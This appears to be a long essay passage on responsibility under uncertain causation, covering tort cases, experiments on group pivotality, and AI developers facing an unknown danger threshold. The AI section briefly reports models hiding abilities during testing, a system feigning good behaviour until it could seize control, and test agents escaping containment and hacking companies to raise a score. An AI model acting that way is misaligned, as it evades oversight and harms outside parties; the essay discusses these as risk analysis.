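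The court would have to extend the hunters' rule modestly, from two equally likely suspects to three with unequal odds. It would also have to stop the second and third firms from using those odds as a defense. Otherwise each could show that it probably did not cause the harm, and the first firm would have to pay for everything.

*Sindell* would fit if the percentages were shares of the market for an interchangeable product. *Bonnington* does not fit, because only one firm did the damage. The table's figures for *Bonnington* assume instead that the chemical built up, that all three releases made the loss worse, and that they caused 50, 30 and 20 per cent of it. A court would have to extend *Fairchild* or *Barker* well beyond asbestos to use either here. Lord Walker, one of the judges in *Barker*, wanted to confine the principle to mesothelioma and conditions that arise in a similar way. Only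 Parliament could extend the 2006 Act.

If all three firms can pay and they divide the bill according to each firm's chance of having caused the harm, they pay £450,000, £270,000 and £180,000 under every rule that compensates the victim. The rules differ mainly in who bears the loss when a firm cannot pay. Under joint liability, if the first firm is insolvent, the other two might split its share three to two and pay £540,000 and £360,000 in total. Under several liability, the victim goes without the first firm's £450,000.

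### Responsibility for risk, or fairness to the victim

Proportionate liability resembles the view that responsibility scales with the probability of having been decisive, but it uses the probability given that the loss occurred, not the one the firm faced when it acted. Suppose the three releases originally had chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 per cent of causing the loss. The third firm took a 1 in 500 risk, but it pays a fifth of the damages because its release accounts for a fifth of the total risk. If the other firms had released nothing and the same loss had occurred, the third firm would owe all £900,000, even though its conduct and the risk it took would have been the same.

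Fairness between the victim and the wrongdoers explains more of the rules. In mesothelioma cases, an employer responsible for a fifth of the risk might have had to pay a fifth of the damages. The 2006 Act could make it liable for all of them, but nobody thinks this made it five times as guilty. The amount it finally pays may also depend on whether another employer has gone bankrupt. In *Barker*, Lady Hale held that the damage was the disease, not the risk of it, but she supported proportionate shares because she thought it fair for employers that might have caused the disease to pay according to the risk they had added. She also said that the law of tort, which covers negligence, generally exists to make people pay for the damage they have done, not to punish them.

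These rules still require fault, so a firm that took proper care owes nothing even if it is the most likely cause. But the size of an award is poor evidence of how much blame a firm deserves, and it does not settle whether causing a harm adds to blame.

Dividing damages by probability also works badly for shared thresholds. The three firms' chances add up to 100 per cent because exactly one of them caused the loss, but the sixty actors are either all pivotal or none of them is. If everyone knew that the threshold was between 41 and 60, each actor would have a 1/20 chance of having been pivotal, and charging each a twentieth of the loss would raise three times the amount needed. If everyone knew that the threshold was 30, this method would raise nothing. A court would do better to charge each actor a sixtieth of the loss for contributing one of the sixty acts. That would mean applying the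 later version of *Bonnington* to a harm that does not get worse with each contribution.

### Charging for risk alone

All these rules apply only after somebody has been harmed. Even Lord Hoffmann, who called the risk itself the damage, allowed a claim only if the worker had developed the disease. Corus's barrister avoided calling the worker's claim a claim for risk, in case people who had never fallen ill began to sue.

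The House of Lords had considered a related claim in *Gregg v Scott* (2005). A doctor negligently told Mr Gregg that a lump was harmless, and the delay in treating his cancer greatly reduced his chance of long-term survival. He could not prove that prompt treatment would probably have given him a normal lifespan, so he claimed for the increased chance of an early death. The judges rejected his claim by a majority. Lord Hoffmann later explained that they were concerned that allowing it would change the rule for all medical negligence. He said they did not object in principle to treating a lost chance as damage, and courts had compensated people for other lost chances, such as the chance of winning a beauty contest.

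One reason to charge firms for the risks they impose is that what they pay for actual harm depends partly on luck. Suppose a firm exposes 1,000 workers to dust, giving each an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of an illness that causes a £900,000 loss. The expected loss is £900,000, but there is about a 37 per cent chance that nobody falls ill and the firm pays nothing. The firm may also have closed before anyone falls ill, since the first malignant cell of mesothelioma typically develops thirty years or more after exposure. Charging the firm £900 per worker at the time of exposure would make it pay while it still exists, and nobody would later have to work out whose dust caused which illness.

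Waiting for the harm before making a firm pay is even less effective when the loss could exceed everything the firm owns. A firm worth £1 million that takes a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a £1 billion loss creates an expected loss of £1 million. Because it cannot pay more than it has, its expected payment is only £1,000.

The main argument against such a charge is that compensation is supposed to make up for a loss. If the firm paid £900 directly to each worker, those who stayed healthy would receive money for an illness they never had, and anyone who fell ill would have £900 instead of £900,000. Courts would also have to put a figure on risks before there were any injuries to count. And almost everyone, including every driver, imposes small risks on other people.

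Putting the £900 payments into a fund that compensates whoever falls ill would solve the first problem. If enough firms contributed and the risk estimates were right on average, the fund could pay each victim in full. This charge would be more like compulsory insurance than damages, and a regulator could collect it without waiting for anyone to sue. The charge would still depend on a reasonable estimate of the risk, which is hardest to make for a new activity that has not yet harmed anyone.

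## How people act and assign blame when no one knows who was decisive

People who don't have to pay for the risks they impose must decide for themselves how much a small chance of causing harm matters, whereas a firm that must pay for every such risk has a financial reason to care. Economists have studied these decisions by offering people money for acts that might determine whether a harm occurs. Psychologists have studied how people divide responsibility among the members of a group.

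### Ten euros or a mouse

*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) reports an experiment in which 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, chose between money and the life of a mouse. They read that the mouse was young and healthy and would live for about two years if spared, and they watched a video of mice dying in a gas-filled cage. Of these, 124 chose alone. They could either take €10 and have the experimenters kill one mouse, or take nothing and let it live.

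The other 128 were in groups of eight, and each group had eight mice. Every member again received €10 for choosing to kill and nothing for refusing, whatever the others did. But if even one member chose to kill, all eight mice died.

In these groups, one member taking the money was therefore enough to kill all eight mice, and everyone knew it. Taking the money was decisive only if the other seven members all refused. The members chose at the same time, and nobody told them afterwards what the others had done. Those who took the money knew that the mice would die, but never learned whether the mice would have died anyway.

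Of the people who chose alone, 46.0 per cent took the money, compared with 58.6 per cent of those in groups. If being in a group had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 25, so the evidence is reasonable but not overwhelming. At least one member of every group took the money, so all the mice in the groups died.

That last result comes mostly from the rule. If being in a group had no effect on behaviour, and members refused as often as people did alone (54 per cent of the time), all eight would have refused in fewer than one group in a hundred, and nearly all the mice would still have died. The evidence of a psychological effect is the rise of 12.6 percentage points in the share of people who took the money.

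Whether group members acted worse than people who chose alone depends on their chance of being pivotal. A pivotal vote killed eight mice, so a vote to kill had the same expected harm as killing one mouse if that chance was one in eight. Since only about 41 per cent of group members refused, the chance that seven randomly chosen members would all refuse was about 1 in 500, and the expected harm of a vote to kill was about a sixtieth of a mouse. The members did not know this, and about half put their chance of being pivotal above 10 per cent, including about a quarter who put it above 35 per cent.

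### Beliefs about being pivotal

Falk and colleagues attribute the higher killing rate to what they call the diffusion of being pivotal. On their account, most people compare the value of €10 with how morally bad they consider the deaths, multiplied by the chance that refusing the money would prevent them. Suppose someone considers causing the deaths of eight mice as bad as losing €40. That person should refuse the money if the chance that the other seven will refuse is more than one in four, and take it if the chance is lower.

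The members' answers fit this account. Right after choosing, they estimated how likely it was that the other seven had all refused, and those who gave higher estimates had taken the money much less often. In an earlier version of the paper, Falk and Szech (2017) report that 17 people guessed that nobody else in their group had voted to kill, and only one of those 17 had voted to kill. About 18 per cent of those who were certain they could not save the mice still refused the money. From the whole pattern, Falk and colleagues estimate that about 14 per cent of people would refuse whatever the odds.

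Because people stated their beliefs after choosing, someone who had taken the money might have said that others probably did too, to feel better about it. To check this, Falk and colleagues asked 87 people with no stake in the result to predict the choices in a second experiment. Their average estimate was close to that of the participants, so there is little sign that participants adjusted their beliefs to excuse themselves. But people may also expect others to be as kind or selfish as they are. Beliefs and choices would then be correlated even if the beliefs had no influence on the choices, and the average belief need not be distorted.

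The second experiment replaced the mice with a charity for children with cancer. People who chose alone could keep €10 or have €15 go to the charity. In the groups of eight, the charity received €120 if all eight members gave up their €10, and otherwise nothing. In some groups the members chose simultaneously, and in others they chose in turn, seeing what earlier members had done. Everyone in the groups, and most of those who chose alone, then faced the same choice a second time without advance notice.

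| Share who took the money | Alone | Group of eight, all at once | Group of eight, in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice | 46.0% | 58.6% | not tested |
| Charity, first round | 39.7% | 58.3% | 72.1% |
| Charity, second round | about 40% | 70.8% | 86.3% |

The groups that chose in turn provide better evidence that pivotality matters, because what each member knew depended on other people's choices and not on the member's own character. In the first round, only eight of the 153 people who learned that somebody before them had already destroyed the donation gave up the money, compared with about two thirds of the 87 who learned that the donation was still intact. The comparison is still imperfect, because someone who sees that an earlier member took the money learns both that refusing is now useless and that other people are willing to be selfish.

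People who chose first in their group took the money 43.3 per cent of the time, about as often as people who chose alone. One reason is that they were too optimistic. On average they thought there was a 31 per cent chance that everyone after them would give up the money, but the donation survived in only two of the 17 groups where the first person did so. Falk and colleagues also suggest that the first person to take the money is closely identified with destroying the donation, even if somebody else would have destroyed it later. That person triggers the loss but may not be pivotal. By the second round, most of the people who chose first had either taken the money already or seen their sacrifice come to nothing, and 76.7 per cent took the money in that round.

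Repetition can itself make people more selfish. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir reran an influential mouse experiment that had seemed to show that trading in markets erodes moral values, and found that the cause was repeated play, not the market. Repetition does not explain the results of the charity experiment, because people who chose alone behaved almost identically in both rounds. In the groups that chose simultaneously, people whose belief in their own influence had fallen were more likely to take the money in the second round.

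Falk and colleagues calculate that if people in groups of eight learned the true odds, practically everyone who responds to the odds would choose to kill. For a group of three with eight mice at stake, they find that everyone's expectations would be correct if 14, 66 or 86 per cent chose to kill. The same people could therefore behave quite well or very badly, depending on what they expected of one another.

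### When one good act is enough

In these experiments, one selfish choice was enough to ruin the result. In other situations, a good result takes only one person's help, as when a single witness reports a crime. Helping is then decisive only if nobody else helps. Psychologists have long known that people are less likely to help when others are present (the *bystander effect*). Campos-Mercade (2020), in *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, asks when this effect leaves the person who needs help worse off.

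In his model, some people think the good result outweighs the burden of helping, and the rest never help. A willing person always helps when alone, but in a group may hold back in the hope that somebody else will help. Suppose the result is worth twice the burden, two people are present, and neither knows whether the other is willing. Helping and holding back are then equally good choices for a willing person if the other has a 0.50 probability of helping. If more than half of all people are willing, the model predicts that each person present will help with a probability of 0.50, so at least one helps with a probability of 0.75. If 90 per cent are willing, the victim would be better off with a single witness, who would help with a probability of 0.90. If only 30 per cent are willing, the willing always help, because the other person is too unlikely to do so. A single witness then helps with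 a probability of 0.30, and at least one of two witnesses helps with a probability of 0.51.

In general, a single person is more likely to produce the good result than a group of n if the proportion of willing people is greater than

1 − (c/b)^(n/(n−1)),

where c is the cost of helping and b is the value of the result to a willing person. In the example, this is 1 − (1/2)², or 3/4.

Campos-Mercade tested the model on 378 people in Hamburg. Each could pay €3 out of €10 so that a recipient who had nothing would receive €5. Payments beyond the first added nothing. After finding out who paid when alone, he placed people in pools of six and told them how many members of their pool had paid. Of those who had paid alone, about 85 per cent paid when they were again the only person deciding, whether few or most of the others in their pool had paid before. When two people were deciding, 69 per cent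 paid if few others had paid before, but only 52 per cent if most had. With three people deciding, the figures were 60 and 40 per cent.

This supports the pivotality explanation more strongly than the estimates in the mouse experiment do, because the experimenter controlled what people knew about one another. People held back more when they had reason to think somebody else would pay. But pivotality does not explain all of the decline. The less generous pools contained on average fewer than one and a half people who had paid when deciding alone, including the person now deciding. That person had very little reason to expect the others to pay, yet the payment rate still fell from about 85 to 60 per cent when three people shared the decision. Campos-Mercade accepts that people in groups may also care less about the recipient, perhaps because they feel less responsible for a bad result.

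The model predicted well who would be better off. In a final stage, people said what they would do for each possible pool of six. If all six had paid when alone, the recipient was 18 percentage points less likely to get the money from two people than from one, but if only one of the six had paid, the recipient was 19 points more likely to get it from two. Campos-Mercade also examined 80 earlier bystander studies and found that a group was more likely than a single person to provide help in 48 of them and less likely in 32. Groups tended to do worse when more than about 80 per cent of people helped alone. He warns that some of this pattern is a statistical artefact, because a study that happens to overestimate how often people help alone will also make groups look worse.

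### Partners who must both agree

A partner can make people behave worse even when neither can claim that the harm would have happened anyway. In *Partners in Crime*, Behnk, Hao and Reuben (2017) describe a game in which a sender advises a receiver which of ten options to choose. One option pays both of them €10, a second pays the receiver €3 and the sender as much as €17, and the other eight are bad for both. The receiver knows only what the message says, and 73 of 79 receivers followed it. By varying the sender's payment, Behnk and colleagues found the smallest extra amount for which each sender would send the harmful message, which recommended the €3 option. Another version had two senders who could not communicate, and the harmful message went out only if both chose it.

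Senders with a partner required €1.40 less on average than senders who decided alone, a large difference given that the average for all senders was €3.28. The difference was about the same whether the harmful message was a lie or an honest announcement that the receiver would get €3.

The diffusion of being pivotal does not easily explain this result. Either sender could block the harmful message by refusing, so whenever it went out, both senders' choices had been pivotal. If one sender refused, the other's agreement did no harm and earned nothing. The chance that a partner would refuse therefore reduced the expected harm and the expected gain in the same proportion, and gave a sender no reason to accept a lower price. In the mouse groups, by contrast, the €10 was certain and only the harm depended on other people. Behnk and colleagues note that theories based on pivotality make no clear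 prediction about their game.

The senders' feelings about the message did change. Senders with a partner rated its acceptability at 2.97 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.33 for senders alone. Among those who sent it, senders with a partner also reported less guilt, at 2.7 compared with 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7. Having a partner lowered the payment senders required only when the partner also had a say in the decision. Senders of the same deceptive message required €3.43 alone and €2.10 with a partner who also decided, but €3.95 when the second sender shared the money and had no say. People seem to feel less responsible when they share a decision, even if they could have prevented the harm by themselves. However, the samples were small, and the comparison of guilt is based on fewer than thirty harmful messages.

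Groups do not always behave worse than individuals. *How Does Group-Decision Making Affect Subsequent Individual Behavior?* (2022) reports that the two made similar choices about how much money to give a recipient. Social norms may explain some of the variation. In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) tested whether people take money more readily when somebody else would take it if they refused. Their data are consistent with a clear norm against the selfish act limiting the use of this excuse. The 2017 version, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, states this more firmly: people did not use the excuse when a norm classed the act as immoral, but were more inclined to use it when there was no norm. The lack of a clear norm against killing a mouse might help to explain the behaviour in the mouse groups, since nearly half of the people who chose alone were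 willing to kill one for €10.

### Groups that cannot see the threshold

Everyone in the mouse and charity groups knew the threshold and was unsure only about the other members. In 2012 the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied what happens when the threshold itself is uncertain. Group members could contribute their own money to avert a shared loss, but only if their total contributions reached a threshold would the loss be averted. When they knew the threshold, groups usually gave enough. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference, but uncertainty about the threshold caused cooperation to collapse. In another experiment, published in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups often succeeded if the range of possible thresholds was narrow enough.

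An example with invented numbers shows why the location matters so much. Suppose ten people will each lose $20 unless they contribute $100 between them. If the other nine have given $90, the tenth person's contribution is plainly pivotal, because giving $10 avoids a $20 loss and giving any less wastes everyone's money. Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be any whole number of dollars from $51 to $150. Once the group has given $50, each further dollar has a 1 in 100 chance of averting the loss. That chance is worth $2 to the group but only 20 cents to the person who gives the dollar. Everyone would be better off if all ten gave $15, but each has a selfish reason to give less.

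Self-interest is enough to make people in this position hold back, because they cannot see a threshold that would make any particular dollar decisive. They do not have to deceive themselves or feel less guilty. The collapse of cooperation is therefore weak evidence about whether the players thought they were excused. They were risking their own money as well as other people's, and a player who gave nothing might still have felt to blame when the loss came.

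### How people judge others

People's judgements of others are more direct evidence about responsibility. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) begins with a real case in which three police marksmen shot a barrister who was aiming a gun at them during a siege in London. The post-mortem found three wounds, any one of which would have killed him. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, each marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1/3, because his shot would have been pivotal only if the other two had held their fire. The barrister's decision to aim his gun scores 1, because the police would not otherwise have fired. An inquest found the shooting lawful, so these scores describe who caused the death, not who deserves blame.

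Lagnado and colleagues think that ordinary judgements depend on both *pivotality*, how close the person's act came to deciding the outcome, and *criticality*, how important the person seemed to the outcome before anybody acted. They measure pivotality as Chockler and Halpern do.

A person can turn out to be pivotal without having seemed essential beforehand. Suppose a quiz team of four wins a point if at least one member knows the answer, and only Anna does. Suppose also that four acrobats form a human triangle that will collapse if any of them slips, and none does. Anna and all four acrobats were pivotal, so Chockler and Halpern give each of them a score of 1. But before the question, the team did not seem to depend on Anna, because any of the others might have known the answer, whereas the acrobats' display depended on all four from the start. On Lagnado and colleagues' model, a person's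 importance before the outcome also affects how much credit people give them.

The two measures also differ for failures. If all four members of the quiz team answer wrong, each was pivotal, because one correct answer would have won the point. Each therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the loss, although none had seemed indispensable. If all four acrobats slip, each has a degree of responsibility of only 1/4, because the other three would have had to keep their footing for that acrobat's slip to matter. But everyone knew in advance that the display depended on each acrobat, so a model that includes criticality can assign them more blame than one based on pivotality alone.

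Lagnado and colleagues tested a model that combines pivotality and criticality in an experiment that varied both. They report that the results support the model, which also explains people's judgements in their earlier studies. Chockler and Halpern's measure accounts only for pivotality, but it does allow several people to be fully responsible for the same outcome. The experiments suggest that people judge responsibility this way, rather than dividing a fixed amount of it among the group.

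Criticality may also help explain why people would blame all ten marksmen in a firing squad with one live rifle. Before they fire, each looks as important as the others, and afterwards only one turns out to have been pivotal. If people judge by both standards, we would expect them to blame all ten to some extent and the man with the live rifle most. Lagnado and colleagues did not test this extension of their model. They focused on teams whose members shared the same knowledge and intentions, and left blame for a fuller theory.

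People harmed by a decision also seem to care about who was pivotal. In 2015 Björn Bartling, Urs Fischbacher and Simeon Schudy reported an experiment in which people voted in turn on how to divide money between themselves and recipients who had no vote. The recipients could then punish individual voters by reducing their earnings. They punished pivotal voters significantly more than other voters for an unpopular result. Some voters seemed to anticipate this, and voted so that someone after them would cast the decisive vote.

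When people vote in turn, everyone sees which vote completes the majority, even if a later voter would have completed it anyway. Extra punishment for that voter may be a response to triggering the outcome as much as to being pivotal. The first person to take the money in the charity groups was visible in the same way. When nobody can see who completed the total, as with the lake, victims cannot single anyone out, and the experiment does not show whether they would punish everyone, punish everyone less, or not punish at all.

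The receivers in the message game had no reason to make excuses for the senders, but they too rated the harmful message as somewhat more acceptable when two senders had agreed to it (3.08 compared with 2.60). The difference was on the edge of statistical significance. If it is real, sharing a decision eases the consciences of those who make it and also leads the people they harm to judge the act less harshly.

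### From moral psychology to responsibility

These experiments show that people respond to the chance of being pivotal and also to other things, such as having a partner or visibly being first. The results can therefore correct philosophers' claims about what everybody thinks. For example, anyone who claims that common sense divides responsibility into equal shares has to explain why people hold several members of a team fully responsible.

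People who take the money may still think they are responsible. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who went to prison for his part in the Enron fraud, said that if he had refused, the company would have found somebody else. Falk and colleagues report that he added "but that doesn't excuse it". Some of the people who voted to kill the mice may have thought the same. The experimenters measured what they did and how likely they thought they were to be pivotal, but not whether they considered themselves innocent.

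Even a sincere and widespread judgement can be mistaken. Each sender with a partner could have protected the receiver by refusing, just as a lone sender could. Those with partners felt less guilty, but we have reason to distrust that feeling unless someone can explain why a partner's agreement should make one's own less serious. Only eight of 153 people gave up their €10 when the donation was already lost, but being in the minority does not make them wrong about what they owed.

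Psychological findings can nevertheless affect the responsibility of whoever sets up a group. If a manager knows that people behave worse when any one of eight signatures can approve a harmful order, the manager has a reason not to organise the work that way. Falk and colleagues recommend that organisations assign responsibility to individuals instead. A manager who ignored this evidence might share the blame for what the group did, without reducing anyone else's.

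Knowing everyone's choices and beliefs doesn't settle the hardest question, which is what blame should depend on. Suppose a woman in one of the mouse groups thought there was an even chance that the other seven would refuse the money, and she took it. By her own estimate, her choice would kill four mice on average, but two others also took the money, so she made no difference. A man who chose alone killed one mouse for certain. People who think blame depends on the risk a person knowingly accepts will blame the woman more, while those who think it depends on the difference a person made will blame the man more. A survey could show which view is more popular, but that would give people who hold the other view no reason to change their minds.

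## AI developers and investors facing an unknown danger threshold

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems may be taking the same kind of gamble as the sixty actors, with far more at stake. Each generation of systems is more capable than the last, and several of the companies' leaders have said that a sufficiently capable system could escape human control or even kill everyone. Nobody knows how capable such a system would have to be, so a developer about to release a new one can at best estimate the chance that it has reached that point.

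### Written limits and the danger threshold

In AI policy, a threshold is usually a limit that people set. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish two kinds. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, such as being able to help a terrorist acquire a biological weapon, at which a company or regulator considers a system too risky without further safeguards. A *risk threshold* is a limit on how likely a harm of a given size may be. Under American aviation rules, for example, failures that would stop a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a plant unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year.

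The *danger threshold* is the level of capability at which a system would cause a catastrophe. Nobody chooses it or knows where it is. It may also move, since better safeguards could make a more capable system safe.

A capability threshold is therefore partly a guess about the danger threshold. Ideally, a company would decide how much risk is acceptable and then work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level. But Koessler and her colleagues thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions, and recommended that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are easier to check. The 166 experts who answered the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* by Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) generally agreed that reliable ways of estimating the risk are lacking. They also worried that companies might underestimate risks, deliberately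 or not, to stay below a limit.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, explains why passing a company's tests proves so little. He describes the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, which graded each model from low to critical on cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. The worst grade counted as the model's overall level of risk and determined whether OpenAI could release it. Häggström sees three problems with such tests:

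- Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the situations that a model will meet once millions of people use it.
- A capable model may realise that it is being tested and hide what it can do.
- Testing a model means running it, so a model that could manipulate people would already have access to the testers.

An incident in July 2026 illustrates the last problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that agents OpenAI was testing broke out of the closed system meant to contain them, got online and hacked at least two other companies, all to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

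Passing a safety test is still some evidence that a system is below the danger threshold. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that its new system is past the threshold, and that its tests would catch 80 per cent of such systems and never fail a safe one. A pass then lowers the chance to 0.4 per cent. If dangerous systems are good at hiding their abilities and the tests would catch only 20 per cent of them, a pass lowers the chance only to 1.6 per cent. In either case, the developer does not learn how far away the threshold is, and has to assess the risk again for its next system.

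A developer might also cross the danger threshold without noticing. Häggström points out that users keep discovering new abilities in models for many months after release. A system that intended to seize control would have good reason to behave well until it could succeed. The lack of a disaster so far would then be weak evidence of safety, as it is for the skaters on thin ice in Liski and Salanié's model.

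### Whether there is a trigger

The discussion so far assumes that a single system or release would cause the disaster. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list several routes to catastrophe, which they define as the death of at least 100 million people or something comparably bad. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking. They stress that these dangers could arise at many stages, including long after the first AGI.

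An AI system with goals of its own could take over. This could have a trigger, but the trigger might be the system's training or its first use inside the company rather than its release. Somebody could also use an obedient system to dominate the world, in which case the user would take the last decisive step. Or a country might start a war to stop its enemy from building AGI first.

The remaining routes are gradual. Rapid changes might weaken one institution after another until society collapses, or people might hand over more and more decisions to AI until they can no longer take them back. These routes resemble the overfished lake in that many companies and users would contribute, and there may be no sharp point at which the damage becomes irreversible.

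AI danger might also lack a trigger in another way. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms whose AI becomes more capable while safety, meaning both research and society's preparedness, improves at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible only once the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the level of safety. It can then happen at any moment, and it never becomes less likely as the gap widens. Even if both firms stop, the risk continues until safety catches up.

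Suppose the risk is 1 per cent a month whenever capability is ahead of safety, and that safety needs six months to catch up. A firm that pauses immediately still exposes everyone to a total risk of about 6 per cent. If it keeps capability six months ahead of safety for two years, the risk over that period is about 21 per cent. In the simple model of a single fatal step, by contrast, a firm that stops just short of the threshold runs no further risk.

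If disaster strikes in the fourth month of the pause, nobody did anything that month to trigger it, but the firm is still responsible for letting capability get ahead of safety and for how long it stayed there. Someone who parks a lorry with bad brakes on a hill is likewise responsible for leaving it there overnight. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, capability cannot fall, but a real company could withdraw a dangerous system from use, unless other people already had copies, so it cannot assume that building nothing new is enough.

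The harm can also be overdetermined. In this model, the risk depends only on the more capable firm. If the two firms are equally capable and both are ahead of safety, then had either one held back, everyone would still have faced the same risk from the other.

### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström's main argument concerns a single release. He imagines a taxi driver who reaches a canal just as the bridge begins to lift, and asks a passenger travelling with two close relatives whether to try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. Häggström compares this with the choice Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, faced in August 2025, when the company was about to release its model GPT-5.

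There are differences, but Häggström thinks they count against Altman. The taxi passenger knows the odds, whereas nobody has a reliable estimate for a new AI model. GPT-5 might do far more good than saving five minutes, but eight billion lives were at stake instead of four. And the taxi driver at least asked. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Releasing a sufficiently capable AI system could kill everyone.
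2. Anyone who imposes such a risk on others must first show convincingly that it is small.
3. AI companies cannot show this, because their tests are inadequate.
4. The people at risk have not agreed to take it.
5. So it is wrong for the companies to keep building and releasing more powerful systems.

Häggström would not object to a risk of 1 in 10^30, which he thinks is smaller than the chance of setting off a global catastrophe by crossing the street. A one in a million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he takes very seriously, but he doubts that simply multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms is a sound way to decide. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has called the highest risk of extinction that a person would accept for the sake of AI their "Faust parameter", and put his own at 2 per cent. Häggström does not give a figure for his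 own, but says it is far below the current risk, which he puts well into double digits.

He also warns against applying such a limit to each release separately. If every release carried an independent 2 per cent risk of human extinction, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. If the releases were instead all safe or all unsafe for the same reason, such as whether a certain training method works, 35 might be hardly more dangerous than one. But a company cannot assume this, especially when each model has new abilities.

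On the fourth premise, Häggström accepts that the rule doctors follow, under which each patient can refuse, would not work here because any one person could veto a technology that affects everybody. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which well-informed voters consider the risks of AI. This standard seems reasonable, since governments impose many risks on people who voted against them, but it gives companies little guidance while no such election is in prospect.

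OpenAI released GPT-5, and it caused no such catastrophe. That does not refute Häggström, just as landing safely on the far side of the canal would not show that the jump was a good idea. He mentions an earlier gamble, the first nuclear test in 1945. Physicists had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and thought it very unlikely, but their report still recommended further work. Given what they knew, there was a small chance that the test would end life on Earth, although we now know that it could not have ignited the atmosphere.

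The argument is more persuasive against AI development as a whole than against GPT-5. Someone could agree that the total risk is a double-digit percentage and still think that this one model added almost nothing to it. But if every company can say this about every model, there will never be a particular release that somebody should have stopped.

AI executives cannot claim to be unaware of the danger. Häggström cites Altman's remark that the worst case would be "lights out for all of us", and notes that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, another leading developer, has put the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. Whether these executives are reckless depends on whether anything could justify knowingly taking a risk that large.

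### What holding back would cost

One possible justification for building AI is the good it could do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) predicts that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Amodei argues that not building AI would deprive people of such benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, but that building it too fast would be reckless.

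The benefits of AI are a good reason to build it eventually, but a weaker reason to build it quickly. Suppose that each year's delay would lead to six million deaths that AI could have prevented (an invented figure). Six million is 0.075 per cent of eight billion, so a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of everyone's death by more than 0.075 percentage points. Counting future generations as well as people now alive would strengthen the case for delay, though Häggström thinks there is no need to argue about people a million years from now when everyone alive today may be in danger.

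Aaronson accepts a 2 per cent risk for a different reason. He thinks AI could save humanity from other things that might destroy it. If he is right, delay has a risk of its own, which we should subtract from the risk that delay avoids.

Delay might also achieve less than it seems to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report the argument that slowing AI would also slow safety research, because researchers need powerful systems to study and perhaps to help with the work. Amodei gives a similar reason for having opposed a pause in 2023. He says that trying to make AI safe by studying the models of that time was like doing psychology experiments on bacteria. But he thinks today's models are capable enough to learn a great deal from, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

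### Racing towards a shared disaster

The other common justification is that a rival will build the dangerous system anyway. Häggström lists this among the likely motives of AI companies, but says that explaining behaviour does not excuse it. Economists have tried to work out when a purely self-interested developer would hold back.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, imagines two players racing to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I and, if the system is safe, wins nearly all of its value V. If it is not safe, both players suffer a loss D. Let π be the probability that it is safe. When the loser gets nothing, the payoffs are

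Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels out when the player compares the two. A player prefers to lead whenever V is greater than I/π, however bad the disaster would be.

Suppose that deployment costs $10 billion, the system is worth $50 billion, the chance of safety is 0.9 and a disaster would cost each player $1,000 billion. The leader can expect to lose $65 billion and the follower $100 billion, so both try to lead. If neither deployed, neither would lose anything. Tan calls the range of values in which players deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region". A costlier disaster enlarges this region because it makes deployment a worse investment without making either player less eager to go first.

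The result is worse still if each player thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's. Suppose a player puts its own system's chance of being safe at 0.95 and its rival's at 0.90. Deploying first would then cut its expected losses from disaster by $50 billion, which is more than the cost of deploying, so it would deploy even a worthless system. Both players may reason this way, although at most one of them can have the safer system.

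Tan's conclusion depends on the strong assumption that nobody can reduce the danger by holding back. The disaster cancels out only because a player who waits becomes the follower, and the other player then deploys with the same chance of disaster. That assumption may sometimes be true, but a developer who says "someone else will do it" needs to show that it is. Tan also finds ways to remove the incentive to go first, such as making the leader liable for the damage or sharing the prize. If the follower received half the value, nobody would gain by going first.

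Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose their speed continually and can see what the other is doing, and these firms sometimes slow down. The firms care only about profit, which grows with their own capability, shrinks with their rival's and ends permanently if there is a disaster. Let α measure how fast a firm's own progress raises its profit, β how fast its rival's progress lowers it, and g how fast safety improves, where 1 is the firms' top speed. The outcome depends on the *effective hazard*, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make endless racing worth as much as it is under the actual risk:

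- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing at top speed is stable, and the firms cannot sustain *pacing*, in which neither moves ahead of safety.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and racing is not.

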